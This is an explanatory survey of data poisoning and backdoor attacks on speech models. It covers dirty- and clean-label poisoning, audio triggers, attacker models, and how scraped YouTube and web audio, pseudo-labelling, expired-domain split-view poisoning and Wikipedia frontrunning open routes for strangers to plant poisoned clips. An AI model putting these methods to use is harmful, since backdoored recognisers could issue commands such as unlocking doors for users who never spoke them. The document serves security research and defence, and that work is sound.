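# Data poisoning of speech models trained on unverified internet and client-contributed audio

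## What is data poisoning, and how does a speech model learn from recordings?

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone changes some of the examples a machine-learning model learns from, or adds new ones, so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. For a speech model, the examples are recordings, usually with a transcript, a word label or a speaker's name attached. Developers collect them from websites, volunteers and users' devices, in quantities too large for anyone to check by ear. OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper learned from 680,000 hours of audio (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Speech and Language Processing*), which would take one person about 78 years to get through, listening day and night.

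*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against software that wrote signatures for detecting computer worms. It also lists real incidents in which users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay within a day in 2016, spammers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter, and someone fed near-copies of a ransomware family to the virus-scanning service VirusTotal. None of these three systems was a speech model, but all of them kept learning from whatever strangers sent in.

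Poisoning differs from evasion, which leaves training alone and alters the input when the model is used. In an evasion attack on a voice assistant, the attacker adds faint, carefully computed noise to the spoken words "turn on the lights", and an unpoisoned model transcribes something else. The attacker has to do this each time they want an error. Successful poisoning creates a fault in the model itself, which can then make errors even on audio that nobody has altered.

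### From waveform to output

A microphone follows changes in air pressure, and a computer measures the signal at regular intervals. The usual sampling rate for microphone speech is 16,000 measurements a second, according to *Phonetics and Speech Feature Extraction*, so a one-second recording of "turn on the lights" becomes a list of 16,000 numbers. A recording can hold only frequencies up to half its sampling rate, here 8,000 Hz, so an attacker can't hide a signal in this one at frequencies too high for people to hear.

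Most speech models do not work on these raw numbers. Software first cuts the waveform into overlapping frames, typically 25 milliseconds long with a new one starting every 10 milliseconds, which gives about 100 frames for the clip. For each frame it computes a spectrum, meaning the amount of energy at each frequency, and pools the result into bands on the mel scale. That scale spaces pitches roughly as listeners perceive them:

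m = 1127 ln(1 + f/700)

Here f is the frequency in hertz and m the pitch in mels. A step from 100 to 200 Hz covers about 133 mels, and a step from 4,000 to 4,100 Hz only about 24, so the bands are fine at the bottom and coarse at the top. After a logarithm, each frame is a list of perhaps 80 or 128 numbers, its features. Whatever an attacker does to a waveform has to survive this conversion, or it never reaches the model. (Some networks learn their own features from the raw waveform, but they too shorten and compress it.)

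The next step depends on the kind of model. The simplest kind, a keyword classifier, picks one label from a fixed list. A classifier for a smart home might have a single label for the phrase "turn on the lights". According to *A Review of Speech-centric Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Feng, Hebbar and colleagues, 2023), the usual dataset for keyword classifiers is Google's Speech Commands, which has 105,829 recordings of 35 common words from 2,618 speakers.

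A speech recogniser must be able to output any sentence. Older hybrid recognisers do this in two steps. A neural network scores every frame against a set of short sound states, several to a word, and a decoder then searches for the most probable sequence of words, using a model of which states and words may follow one another. An attacker who wants to turn "on" into "off" in such a system has to change a whole run of frame decisions, and the resulting word sequence must also be probable under the decoder's model. *VENOMAVE* (Aghakhani, Schönherr and colleagues, 2020) presented a targeted poisoning attack on a hybrid recogniser and still called hybrids the state of the art, but that description is now out of date. Jurafsky and Martin's 2026 draft treats hybrids as history and teaches end-to-end models, in which one network maps audio features to text.

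In the commonest end-to-end design, an encoder turns the frames into a shorter series of vectors and a decoder writes the text piece by piece, each piece depending on the audio and on the text so far. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce this quantity, the loss:

L = −[log p(y₁ | X) + log p(y₂ | y₁, X) + log p(y₃ | y₁, y₂, X) + …]

X is the audio, and y₁, y₂ and so on are the successive letters or word pieces of the transcript. The loss is high when the model gives the transcript's next piece a low probability. The formula does not measure whether the transcript is accurate. If the speaker says "on" and the transcript reads "off", training raises the probability of "off" for that sound. The crudest form of poisoning exploits this.

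Another end-to-end method, connectionist temporal classification (CTC), outputs a letter or a blank for every frame, then merges repeats and deletes the blanks, so that "ll-ii-g-h-tt-s" becomes "lights". It depends on the transcript in the same way. Some recognisers, however, get most of their training without transcripts. HuBERT first learns to predict the sound units in hidden stretches of audio, and developers then fine-tune it on a smaller transcribed set. An attacker can poison only the audio in the first stage, because there are no transcripts to falsify.

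Speaker verification checks who is speaking, regardless of the words. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (Kamel, Sood and colleagues, 2025) divides it into three stages. In training, the network learns from many voices to turn a recording into an embedding, a list of numbers that should be similar for two clips of one person and different for two people. At enrolment, a user records a few samples and the system stores their embedding. At recognition, the system compares a new clip with the stored embedding and accepts the speaker if the similarity passes a threshold. Raising the threshold rejects more genuine users but admits fewer impostors, and the equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the rates of false rejection and false acceptance are equal. An attacker can introduce bad recordings at enrolment as well as in training.

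Speech language models are the newest of the four. *Towards General Auditory Intelligence* (2025) describes the standard design as an audio encoder, an adapter and a large language model. The adapter converts the encoder's output into the kind of vectors the language model normally receives for text. In *Spark-Audio 1.0 Technical Report* (2026), the encoder produces 50 vectors a second and the adapter reduces them to 12.5, so a one-second command such as "turn on the lights" reaches the language model as about a dozen vectors. The model can transcribe the speech, translate it or answer questions about it.

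Much of the training that joins the encoder, adapter and language model uses ordinary transcription data. *FireRedAudio* (2026) describes a first stage that trains only the adapter, on pairs of speech and transcripts, while the encoder and language model stay frozen. *Index-ASR Technical Report* (2026) describes a recogniser with the same three parts and a similar first stage, after which the developers train the encoder and adapter in full and adjust the language model lightly. False transcripts in this data would shape the only channel through which the language model receives sound, even while the language model's own weights stay fixed.

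### What the attacker changes

Kamel and colleagues formulate poisoning as one optimisation problem inside another. The attacker chooses a poisoned set, and the victim unknowingly trains on it together with the clean set, finding the weights that minimise the ordinary loss. The attacker's success depends on how those weights behave, so the attacker has to predict the outcome of the victim's training run. Attackers often train a surrogate model as a stand-in for the unknown victim model, craft the poison against it and hope that it also works on the victim's model.

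The simplest goal is to lower accuracy for everyone. The attacker pairs recordings of "turn on the lights" with wrong transcripts, such as "what time is it", and does the same with many other phrases. Vassilev and colleagues note that random relabelling may have to cover a large share of the data, and that developers can usually detect the damage because standard performance measures fall.

Targeted poisoning tries to make a model get one chosen input wrong without altering that input. Suppose an attacker wants the model to transcribe one particular recording of Alice saying "turn on the lights" as "turn off the lights", but still handle her other recordings and other people's commands correctly. The attacker tampers with other clips in the training data so that the model learns the wrong answer for sounds very similar to her recording.

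A backdoor works on many inputs. The attacker adds a trigger, such as a short beep, to a batch of varied training clips and gives them all the transcript "unlock the door". The trained model transcribes "turn on the lights" correctly without the beep, but outputs "unlock the door" when the beep is present. Vassilev and colleagues call backdoors the only attacks in the literature that need control of both the training data and the input to the trained model. With speech, the attacker may not always need to control the input, because researchers have used keyboard clicks and an emotional tone of voice as triggers, and either can occur with no attacker in the room.

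An attacker can pursue any of these goals with either incorrect or correct labels. In mislabelled poisoning, which many papers call dirty-label, the attacker also changes the transcript, so that a clip of someone saying "on" is transcribed as "off". Anyone who plays the clip while reading the transcript can catch the mismatch. In clean-label poisoning, the transcript stays correct and only the audio changes. For the attack on Alice, the attacker could take real, correctly transcribed recordings of "turn off the lights" and alter them faintly to bring the features of "off" close to those of her "on". For the backdoor, the attacker could add the beep only to clips in which somebody really says "unlock the door".

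Clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples, but they are more realistic attacks, since contributors often can't control the labels. A volunteer for Common Voice, a public collection of read speech, records a sentence they are given and so supplies only the sound. The volunteer could read out something else, but other contributors are supposed to verify the clips. Someone who uploads a captioned video, by contrast, supplies both the sound and the text.

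### Measuring an attack

Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary, unaltered test inputs that the model gets right. For recognisers, researchers report word error rate instead:

word error rate = 100 × (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words in the correct transcript

If the model outputs "turn off the lights" for "turn on the lights", one of the four words is wrong, so the rate is 25%. If the speaker says only "stop" and the model outputs "turn on the lights", it has made four errors, one wrong word and three added ones, on a one-word recording, so the rate is 400%. The measure gives every word equal weight, so swapping "on" for "off" counts the same as swapping "the" for "a". Targeted poisoning also barely changes the rate. In a test set of 50,000 words, one extra error raises it by 0.002 percentage points, and Alice's clip is unlikely to be in the test set anyway.

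Attack success rate is the share of attacked test inputs that produce the attacker's intended output. If 100 test clips contain the beep and the model transcribes 93 of them as "unlock the door", the rate is 93%. Targeted poisoning has only one input per attack, so researchers have to measure the rate by repeating the attack on different targets. In the literature, "ASR" can stand for either attack success rate or automatic speech recognition.

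The poisoning rate is the share of the training data that the attacker has altered, and it causes more confusion than the other measures because it can be calculated from different totals. For example, a training set might have 10,000 clips, 200 of which say "turn on the lights". If the attacker alters 20 of those 200, all by one volunteer who contributed 40 clips in total, the poisoning rate is 0.2% of the training set, 10% of the clips of that phrase and 50% of that speaker's clips. A paper could report any of the three. Some researchers divide by the clean data alone. Kamel and colleagues define the attacker's budget that way, so 500 poisoned clips added to 500 clean ones give a rate of 100%, which most readers would call 50%. Their comparison table lists one attack as altering 10% of the training data and 50% of the enrolment data, but gives only "1%" for another.

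Even when poisoning is always measured as a share of total audio length, the percentage can mislead about how much effort an attack takes. Aghakhani and colleagues poisoned on average 0.17% of one training set (25.44 seconds of audio) and 0.14% of another (116.73 seconds). The smaller percentage was more than four times as much audio. For Whisper's 680,000 hours of training audio, 0.17% would be 1,156 hours, or 48 days of continuous sound. Small experiments alone cannot show whether an attacker would need to poison the same percentage of a very large model's training data or only the same number of seconds.

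### Three attackers

How alarming each of these figures is depends on what the attacker had to control to achieve it. The weakest attacker is the data contributor, who can only put recordings where a developer will collect them and may or may not control the labels. Contributors cannot change the training code or edit the weights, so they can affect the model only through the developer's ordinary training run. They also cannot stop a filter from discarding their clips, and they usually do not know the model's design or when training will take place.

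A malicious client is an attacker in federated learning, where each participating device or organisation, called a client, computes a model update from its own recordings and sends the update to a server instead of the audio. The server combines the updates into a shared model. Someone who controls a client can poison its local recordings, much as a contributor would, but can also send a manipulated update that no honest training would have produced, which is called model poisoning. The attacker cannot alter other clients' recordings or choose how the server combines updates, and their update is one of many.

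The strongest attacker controls the training run or publishes the finished model. This could be an insider, a contractor hired to do the training, or a stranger who uploads a model for others to download. Such an attacker can change the data, labels, code and weights, and can test a backdoor before release and try again if it fails, which the contributor can seldom do. However, this attacker cannot affect a developer who trains from scratch on their own data and code, and a user who downloads the model may retrain it in ways that weaken the backdoor. The backdoor also works only if the trigger is present in the audio when the model is used.

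Laboratory researchers play every role in an attack, so it is easy to credit one kind of attacker with another's results. Vassilev and colleagues cite an attack that hides an unnoticeable audio trigger in live speech. Someone who only contributes recordings could not carry it out, although it resembles a case of tampered recordings, because the method optimises the trigger jointly with the target model during training.

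What an attacker knows is separate from what they control. In a white-box attack, the attacker fully knows the model and its training data. In a black-box attack, they know little or nothing, except perhaps how the model answers queries. A data contributor could have white-box knowledge if the developer has published everything, but that assumption is generous to the attacker. Kamel and colleagues find that targeted poisoning of voice authentication reaches its high success rates under similarly generous assumptions, where the attacker has full access to the training process and knows the model's internals.

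## Why have poisoning attacks on speech been studied less than attacks on images and text?

Feng and colleagues, whose review covers research up to about 2022, found "relatively little work on poisoning attacks and defenses for speech systems". This worried them because developers were increasingly taking data from unverified sources, such as internet posts and the data that clients hold in federated learning.

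In its passages on speech, the review cites eight papers with evasion attacks and four with defences against them, but only two with poisoning attacks. One is the targeted attack by Aghakhani and colleagues. The other, by Ge and colleagues, is meant to protect speakers, who slightly alter their own recordings before sharing them so that a model trained on them without permission performs badly. The six poisoning defences the review describes all come from image research or general machine learning. One of them looks for a trigger by blending a suspicious input with other images and checking whether the model's answer stays unusually constant. A defender of a speech model would have to blend recordings instead, and the review cites nobody who had tried this.

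Two attacks was an undercount, though. Feng and colleagues aimed to cover most, if not all, of the work on four speech tasks, but their poisoning section leaves out four speech backdoor papers, one from 2019 and three from 2022, that *Towards Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against Speech Recognition via Elements of Sound* (2023) cites. It also leaves out a 2021 backdoor attack on speaker verification that Kamel and colleagues list. By July 2023 there was enough work on backdoors alone for Yan, Lan and Yan to survey it in *Backdoor Attacks against Voice Recognition Systems* (2023). Feng and colleagues largely missed backdoors, but the literature was small even with these five papers added.

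### Possible reasons

Researchers seldom explain why others have not studied a topic. Aghakhani and colleagues come closest to doing so for speech poisoning, but two of their points explain why speech is hard to poison. We can only infer that this difficulty discouraged research.

Targeted poisoning is harder against a speech recogniser than an image classifier because the recogniser outputs a sequence, while the image attacker needs only one misclassification. In Aghakhani and colleagues' worked example, turning "eight" into "nine" takes six changed frame decisions, each with its own set of poisoned frames. This may well have discouraged targeted attacks on recognisers, but it can't explain the whole gap, because few people had poisoned keyword classifiers or speaker identification systems either, and those give a single answer, as image classifiers do. Backdoors also avoid much of the problem,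 because the attacker can pair a trigger with a false transcript. *Hidden in Plain Sound* (Bartolini, Stoyanov and Giaretta, 2024) treats long outputs as an opportunity, because a single trigger can make a recogniser like Whisper output a whole phrase, whereas an attacker has to poison a keyword classifier one word at a time.

The second difficulty is that developers usually trained speech recognisers from scratch. Most earlier targeted attacks on images assumed that the victim would freeze a pretrained network and train only a final linear layer. The frozen network maps each image to a fixed point in feature space, so the attacker can compute these points in advance and craft poisoned examples of one class whose points surround the target's point. Any linear layer that assigns all of those examples to that class must also assign the target to it. If the victim trains the whole network from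 scratch, the features change during training and the poisoned examples may no longer surround the target.

Training from scratch was a real obstacle, but image researchers were already getting past it. Feng and colleagues describe Witches' Brew, an image attack from 2020 that steers training and does not rely on fixed features. Speech models are also now more often built in a way that suits the attacker. *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers* (Yun, Ronen and Sharif, 2026) describes two common ways to adapt a public speech model, and in both the developer trains a new model on the features that the public one produces. If training from scratch had been the main deterrent, there should now be many frozen-feature attacks on speech, but most of the recent papers are about backdoors.

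The computing power needed for attacks does little to explain why speech fell behind text, because large language models take at least as much to train and researchers poison those anyway. Researchers do, however, give it as a reason for keeping their speech experiments small. Bartolini and colleagues attacked Whisper Tiny, which has 39 million parameters, because the larger versions need more powerful hardware. Optimising the poison takes a lot of computation even on toy models. Aghakhani and colleagues used surrogate models with about 100,000 parameters and a little over four hours of training audio. With their preferred settings, one attack still took 3.33 hours on average and involved training roughly 55 surrogate models. They tried 30 targets, so a single row of results took about 100 hours. Doing the same with a recogniser on Whisper's scale is not feasible for most university groups.

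The secrecy of commercial training sets is a weaker explanation, because companies that build language models and image generators are secretive too, and speech researchers have plenty of open data, including Common Voice and VoxCeleb, a collection of celebrities' voices from YouTube. Aghakhani and colleagues mention that companies generally don't release their training data, but they say this makes poisoning hard to detect, not that it discouraged research on it. Secrecy also stops outsiders from checking whether a commercial speech recogniser has already learned from poisoned audio, which may have made the threat seem hypothetical.

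The best-supported reason is that speech-security researchers concentrated on evasion attacks, which alter the inputs to a trained model. Aghakhani and colleagues complained that recent papers dealt only with these altered inputs, called adversarial examples, even though a survey of 28 organisations had ranked data poisoning as the most serious threat to machine learning. Kamel and colleagues think most attacks on voice authentication target finished systems partly because such attacks need no access to training. *A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks* (2023) also identifies lack of access as a serious practical obstacle to backdoors in speaker verification. Evasion is also easier to study, because a researcher can try an evasion attack on a voice assistant bought in a shop but has to train a victim model to test a poisoning attack.

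However, image researchers had the same incentive to prefer evasion, and they still produced a large poisoning literature. Part of the remaining difference may be that work on speech started later. The best-known early image backdoor, BadNets, dates from 2017, and the earliest speech backdoor paper mentioned above is from 2019. Clean-label targeted poisoning of images dates from 2018, and Aghakhani and colleagues' version for speech from 2020. Evasion attacks were also developed for images before speech. A later start doesn't explain the difference from text well, because backdoor research on text and speech began at about the same time. Perhaps text now has more poisoning research because many more people work on text, but none of these authors gives figures for this.

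There were few federated speech recognisers to attack. Feng and colleagues report that federated learning was "largely unexplored" for speech compared with images and text. They attribute much of the difficulty to computing power, since most mobile devices could not train a full recogniser. Most papers on federated speech dealt with missing labels and with differences between clients' data. Fewer dealt with privacy risks, although privacy is the usual argument for keeping recordings on people's devices.

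### What researchers have covered since

Kamel and colleagues, who searched for papers up to March 2026, still call poisoning "underexplored in the audio domain" and say that it has no standard benchmarks or threat models. Their search returned 4,957 records, from which they kept 86 studies of attacks on voice authentication. Their table on poisoning and backdoors has only 14 entries, of which at least three are attacks from image research and one is a study of defences. They excluded papers that deal only with speech recognition, so their survey can't show how much research there is on poisoning speech recognisers.

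"Relatively little work" no longer describes research on speech backdoors. A rough count can be made from the reference lists of five papers: *Elements of Sound*, *Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition* (2025), *Mitigating Backdoor Triggered and Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks in Voice Authentication Systems* (2025), *STEP* (2026) and *GDBack* (2026). Judging by titles and counting each cited work once, these lists include at least 19 backdoor attacks on speech systems. Eight concern speaker recognition, and the other 11 concern speech recognition or classification. Targeted poisoning has been studied much less. Kamel and colleagues' table has three entries for it, one of them from image research.

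Papers with "speech recognition" in the title often study models that only choose one word from a short list. Bartolini and colleagues point to nine earlier backdoor papers that focus on these keyword classifiers and use Google Speech Commands as the benchmark. The dataset is convenient because it is free, a classifier trained on it can have only thousands of parameters, and each clip has a single label, so researchers can reuse methods from image research with little change. But the training portion that Aghakhani and colleagues used in their second experiment lasts about 23 hours, roughly 1/29,000 of Whisper's training audio. Experiments on keyword classifiers also can't show whether a trigger would produce a long false sentence, or whether the poison would still work among thousands of hours of varied speech.

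Some recent work still tests attacks only on keyword spotting. Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Pmeta-TLA*, did so with a new trigger that changes the voice in part of a clip. Other researchers have attacked different kinds of speech models. Bartolini and colleagues poisoned the fine-tuning of a full speech recogniser. Huang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Speech Emotion Recognition via TTS-Generated Poisoning*, attacked emotion recognition and describe their study as the first systematic one for that task. Yun and colleagues attacked HuBERT and WavLM, which are acoustic foundation models (general speech models that other developers download and adapt).

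| Study | Task | Model attacked | What the attacker controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartolini and colleagues | Full transcription | Whisper Tiny | A dataset of recordings and transcripts that the victim downloads |
| Huang, Xie and Zhang | Emotion recognition in four languages | Four pretrained speech encoders | Part of the training data, including labels |
| *Pmeta-TLA* | Keyword spotting | Keyword classifiers | The data and the training run |
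| Yun and colleagues | Nine different tasks | HuBERT and WavLM | The published model |

Only the first two involve an attacker who could be someone who only contributes data, and both assume that the attacker controls a large share of it. In Bartolini and colleagues' scenario, the attacker supplies the entire fine-tuning dataset, which was expanded from 700 recordings by seven people. Huang, Xie and Zhang refer to "low poisoning ratios", but the lowest rate they set out to test is 10% of the training set. Poisoning 10% of a small emotion dataset would be far easier than poisoning 10% of a web-scale one. *Pmeta-TLA* presents its method as data poisoning but assumes the attacker can also change the training procedure, so its results provide little evidence about what a volunteer or uploader could do.

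Few studies have tested poisoning on large speech recognisers. In September 2024 Bartolini and colleagues knew of only one other attack on a recogniser of Whisper's type, a preprint by Mengara. Both attacks poison the data used for fine-tuning. The result for Whisper Tiny, the smallest version, doesn't show whether the same poison would work on the largest, which has well over a billion parameters. Yun and colleagues found only one earlier backdoor attack on speech foundation models, and its developers had tested it on a single task.

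A more important gap is poisoning during the original training of large models on web audio, which is what worried Feng and colleagues. None of the 14 entries in Kamel and colleagues' table tests this, and neither do the attacks that Bartolini and colleagues review. Yun and colleagues do not test it either, since their attacker alters a model after its original training and never touches the data it learned from. For now, the case that a stranger could poison a web-scale recogniser is extrapolated from much smaller experiments and from studies of images and text.

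Federated speech recognition is in a similar state. Kamel and colleagues include malicious updates in their classification of threats, but their table of poisoning studies has no attack on a federated speech system. Aghakhani and colleagues say their method is especially harmful for federated learning because nobody can inspect a client's recordings or labels, but they did not run a federated experiment. In their closest test, the attacker and victim had recordings of different speakers, but the victim still trained one model in one place. The test therefore could not show how much of the poison would survive among many clients' updates.

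Defences designed for speech have appeared since 2022. *Mitigating Backdoor Triggered and Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks* is about voice authentication, and *STEP* is a detector for audio backdoors. It is much harder to find a test against an attacker who knows which defence is in place and designs the poison around it. Aghakhani and colleagues warned that such an attacker might get past existing filters, because each filter suits particular attacks, but they didn't test this. Bartolini and colleagues' defence removes non-speech sounds, and they tested it only on non-speech triggers. An attacker who knew about this defence could switch to a spoken trigger, such as the snippet of synthetic speech that Huang, Xie and Zhang use.

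Attack papers give more attention to defenses. *Pmeta-TLA* describes a trigger designed for the possibility that defenders will use other models to screen training clips for poor audio quality or an unnatural pitch or voice. Yun and colleagues tested their backdoor against model pruning, input filtering and prolonged fine-tuning. Only extensive retraining of the whole model could stop it, and the developer would have to repeat that expensive retraining for every task.

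## Where does scraped training audio come from, and how much of it could a stranger control?

Most public speech data now comes from YouTube, where almost anyone can upload. *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh et al., 2024) traces the sources of 95 speech recognition datasets dating from 1990 to 2024. Since 2018, internet videos have replaced telephone calls, recordings by recruited participants and audiobooks as the main sources. YouTube supplied nearly a million hours, and the next most common sources less than 100,000. YouTube's exact share is hard to give because the paper's total for speech, 775,000 hours, is less than its figure for YouTube alone.

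Their audit covers only public datasets, and companies reveal much less about their own data. OpenAI collected the original Whisper's 680,000 hours of audio and the accompanying transcripts from the internet. It has not released the data, as Papi, Gaido and colleagues (2025) complain in *FAMA*, so outsiders can't tell how many of those hours came from YouTube.

Two large public datasets take much of their audio from YouTube. *Granary* (Koluguri, Sekoyan and colleagues, 2025) combines 643,000 hours in 25 European languages from three older collections. About 49% of those hours come from YODAS and YouTube-Commons, which consist of YouTube audio with captions. The rest come from MOSEL, which contributes European Parliament recordings and audiobooks. In *LAION-Audio-XL* (Wijngaard, Förster and colleagues, November 2026), YouTube's share is 88%, not counting YouTube clips from older academic datasets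 that it includes. LAION-Audio-XL is for general audio models, so only 44.8% of its clips are speech, and its captions describe sounds. An older and smaller dataset, The People's Speech (2021), came from a search of the internet for openly licensed English audio that already had transcripts.

| Dataset | Size | Source of the audio | Source of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper's original training data | 680,000 hours | Undisclosed websites | Transcripts found with the audio |
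| YODAS | Over 500,000 hours, more than 100 languages | YouTube | YouTube subtitles |
| YouTube-Commons | At least 255,000 hours | YouTube | YouTube captions |
| The People's Speech | About 30,000 hours | Openly licensed web audio | Transcripts found with the audio |
| Granary | 643,000 hours | YODAS, YouTube-Commons, MOSEL | Whisper large-v3 |
| LAION-Audio-XL | 1.39 million hours | 88% YouTube | Mostly two audio-language models |

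Since developers keep repackaging the same collections, one poisoned upload could end up in several datasets.

### From an upload to a training set

Suppose a stranger uploads a ten-minute video about smart-home gadgets, says "turn on the lights" several times in it and types the captions. The stranger only has to choose a Creative Commons licence to make the video eligible. To protect copyright holders, Wijngaard and colleagues took only YouTube videos with such a licence, and YODAS and YouTube-Commons are also Creative Commons collections.

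YODAS takes its transcripts from YouTube's subtitles, which Koluguri and colleagues call "often unreliable". Even when an uploader wrote them by hand, there is no guarantee that anyone else checked them. A developer who trains directly on these captions is vulnerable to poisoning through mislabelled audio.

After the download, software cuts the recording up. Tadevosyan, Karpov and colleagues (2025) describe a typical pipeline for audio from YODAS and YouTube-Commons in *Unified Semi-Supervised Pipeline for Automatic Speech Recognition*. It converts each file to a single channel at 16,000 samples a second and discards recordings longer than 4,000 seconds. A classifier then identifies the language of segments from each recording, and the pipeline uses a vote across those segments to drop recordings that aren't in the target language. A speech recogniser produces a draft transcript, an alignment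 tool finds when each word starts and ends, and the software cuts the audio into sentences of 1 to 20 seconds.

A stranger doesn't choose where recordings are cut into clips, but the cuts are fairly predictable. If a beep comes in one sentence and "unlock the door" in the next, they may land in separate clips, and the model would never learn to connect them. Wijngaard and colleagues split long recordings at silences, so an attacker could keep the beep and the phrase together by not pausing between them.

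Wijngaard and colleagues extracted 1.18 billion clips from 32.66 million YouTube videos, about 36 per video, and kept 27% of them after removing duplicates, thinning out common content and dropping everything over 30 seconds. The main selection step always kept up to 50,000 valid clips in each detected language and up to a million for each of six emotions, such as anger and fear. An attacker who uploads speech in a language with little material therefore has a much better chance of getting clips into the dataset than one who uploads ordinary English.

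A stranger could also get audio into the dataset by linking to it from a website. Wijngaard and colleagues searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for links to audio files. Their first pass, over crawls from 2021 to 2025, found about 423 million different links. Only about 54% of the links they tried led to a successful download, and 44% of those downloads converted to usable audio. Audio from web crawls and similar collections makes up 7% of the hours in the final dataset. For these files, the pipeline also saved up to five sentences of text on either side of the link as context for the model that writes the caption, so the page's owner may be able to influence the caption through that text.

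### Transcripts written by other models

Granary's developers did not trust the uploaders' captions, so they had Whisper large-v3 transcribe the YouTube audio even where captions existed. Such model-written transcripts are called pseudo-labels. Developers use them because paying people to transcribe hundreds of thousands of hours would cost too much.

FAMA, a family of open speech recognisers for English and Italian, was trained on 152,363 hours of audio. Papi and colleagues took videos from YouTube-Commons, removed music and other non-speech, split the rest into segments averaging 16 seconds and transcribed them with Whisper large-v3. This produced about 16,000 hours. Another 88,000 hours came from MOSEL, and Koluguri and colleagues report that Whisper large-v3 transcribed MOSEL too. Together, these two sources make up 68% of the training audio. The remaining 48,259 hours have trusted transcripts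 from other sources.

A model trained on pseudo-labels also learns their errors, so if the first model makes an error consistently, the second learns it as correct. Koluguri and colleagues give an example from MOSEL in which Whisper transcribed a European Parliament speech but left out the end, including "Colleagues, our debate is closed." A recogniser trained on many such transcripts learns to stop early. Whisper also invents phrases when nobody is speaking, and Koluguri and colleagues had to compile lists of these phrases to filter them out. Random errors do less harm because they differ from clip to clip and partly cancel out.

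Some developers train a speech model on its own transcripts. Tadevosyan and colleagues first train a recogniser on labelled speech until it stops improving, then use it to transcribe all the unlabelled audio. They continue training it on both sets, periodically replacing the transcripts, or pseudo-labels, with new ones from the improved model. In the final stage, a "teacher" model, made by averaging the weights of the best few versions so far, produces the labels. In Portuguese, with 80 hours of labelled speech and 2,000 unlabelled hours, this cut word error rate by up to 40% in relative terms. But the method chooses the best versions by their word error rate on a validation set, and a single targeted error would barely change that rate.

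Pseudo-labelling defeats the simplest attack, in which the uploader captions "on" as "off", because the pipeline doesn't use the caption. But the attacker may be able to regain control of the transcript by fooling the model that writes it. Whisper's weights are public, so the attacker could add faint noise to a clip of "turn on the lights", check on their own computer that Whisper transcribes it as "turn off the lights", and upload it. This evasion attack on Whisper would then poison every model that learns from the mislabelled clip. The noise would have to survive YouTube's compression and the pipeline's conversion and cutting. Neither Koluguri and colleagues nor Papi and colleagues tested for such an attack.

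A backdoor in the labelling model could also spread, but only if the trigger occurs in the audio it labels. If Whisper had learned to write "unlock the door" after a certain beep, a new model trained on its transcripts of ordinary clips would not pick up the backdoor. The attacker would also have to upload clips containing the beep. If the trigger were a common sound, such as keyboard clicks, the attacker would not need to upload any clips.

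### Buying and editing the sources

So far the stranger has had to upload something and hope that a collector takes it. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) looked for ways to be sure that the altered data ends up in the training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* points out that hundreds of earlier papers simply assume that the attacker can alter the training data, and it describes two ways to do so, both for datasets of images or text.

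A method called split-view poisoning works on datasets that consist of a list of links. Maintainers of large image collections often publish only web addresses and captions, because of storage costs, privacy or copyright, and every developer downloads the images afresh. The images at those addresses can change after the list is published. Domain names expire when their owners stop paying, and whoever buys an expired domain can put any image at the listed address, though they can't change the caption.

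Carlini and colleagues checked every domain in ten image datasets and looked up what the expired ones cost. At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of the images in each dataset. $1,000 would have bought at least 0.05% of LAION-400M, which has about 400 million images, and at least 0.61% of FaceScrub, a much older set of faces. Older datasets are generally more vulnerable, but even the newest, COYO-700M, was vulnerable on the day of its release, because its developers had taken nearly a year to collect it and some of the domains had already lapsed.

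To find out whether anyone still downloaded these lists, the researchers bought six domains from each dataset and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, but they returned an error message instead of an image. They also looked for signs that someone had already carried out the attack and found none.

The lack of control over captions mattered little. In a local copy of LAION-400M, Carlini and colleagues chose images that were hosted on domains they could have bought and whose captions already contained the wrong label they wanted the model to give. They replaced those images with poisoned ones and trained a model on the result. With 1,000 poisoned images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, the model misclassified the target image as intended in 60% of attempts. Attacks meant to make a safety filter flag a harmless image as unsafe succeeded more than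 90% of the time.

Their other method, frontrunning, suits sources that anyone can edit but that moderators watch. Wikipedia's volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train on snapshots of the site, which Wikipedia takes twice a month by working through the articles in a fixed order. Carlini and colleagues could predict when a snapshot would reach a given article, usually to within about half an hour. An attacker who edits the article just before then gets the edit into the snapshot permanently, even if a moderator soon reverts it on the live site.

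"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" estimates from past edit records, without any test edits, that an attacker could get malicious text into 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. The researchers don't expect anyone to reach that figure, since Wikipedia would block an account that edited so much. Of the 35 other language editions they examined, 22 were easier to poison than the English one.

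Dataset maintainers can prevent split-view poisoning by publishing a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code that changes if the file changes at all, so that downloaders can discard any file that doesn't match. Six of the datasets added hashes after Carlini and colleagues contacted their maintainers. But websites also resize and re-encode images for harmless reasons, which changes the hash. Of the 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023 and only 1.1 million still matched, so strict checking would discard most of the images still available.

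### Links, copies and edited videos

Split-view poisoning applies most directly to audio files on ordinary websites. Wijngaard and colleagues publish copies of audio where the licence allows redistribution, but they publish links, captions and metadata for audio they crawled themselves. LAION-Audio-XL includes 14.1 million clips from Common Crawl. If the domains hosting these clips lapse as often as those in the image datasets Carlini and colleagues studied, an attacker who controlled 0.01% of the clips would control about 1,400, many of them not speech. Carlini and colleagues didn't measure domains that host audio, so the lapse rate is an assumption.

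YouTube is harder to attack this way because its domain isn't going to expire and an uploader can't put a new recording at an old video's address. The uploader can still rewrite the captions, trim parts out of the video or delete it. Deletion only makes the clip unavailable. Rewritten captions matter only if the developer downloads them afresh instead of using transcripts included in the dataset's own list.

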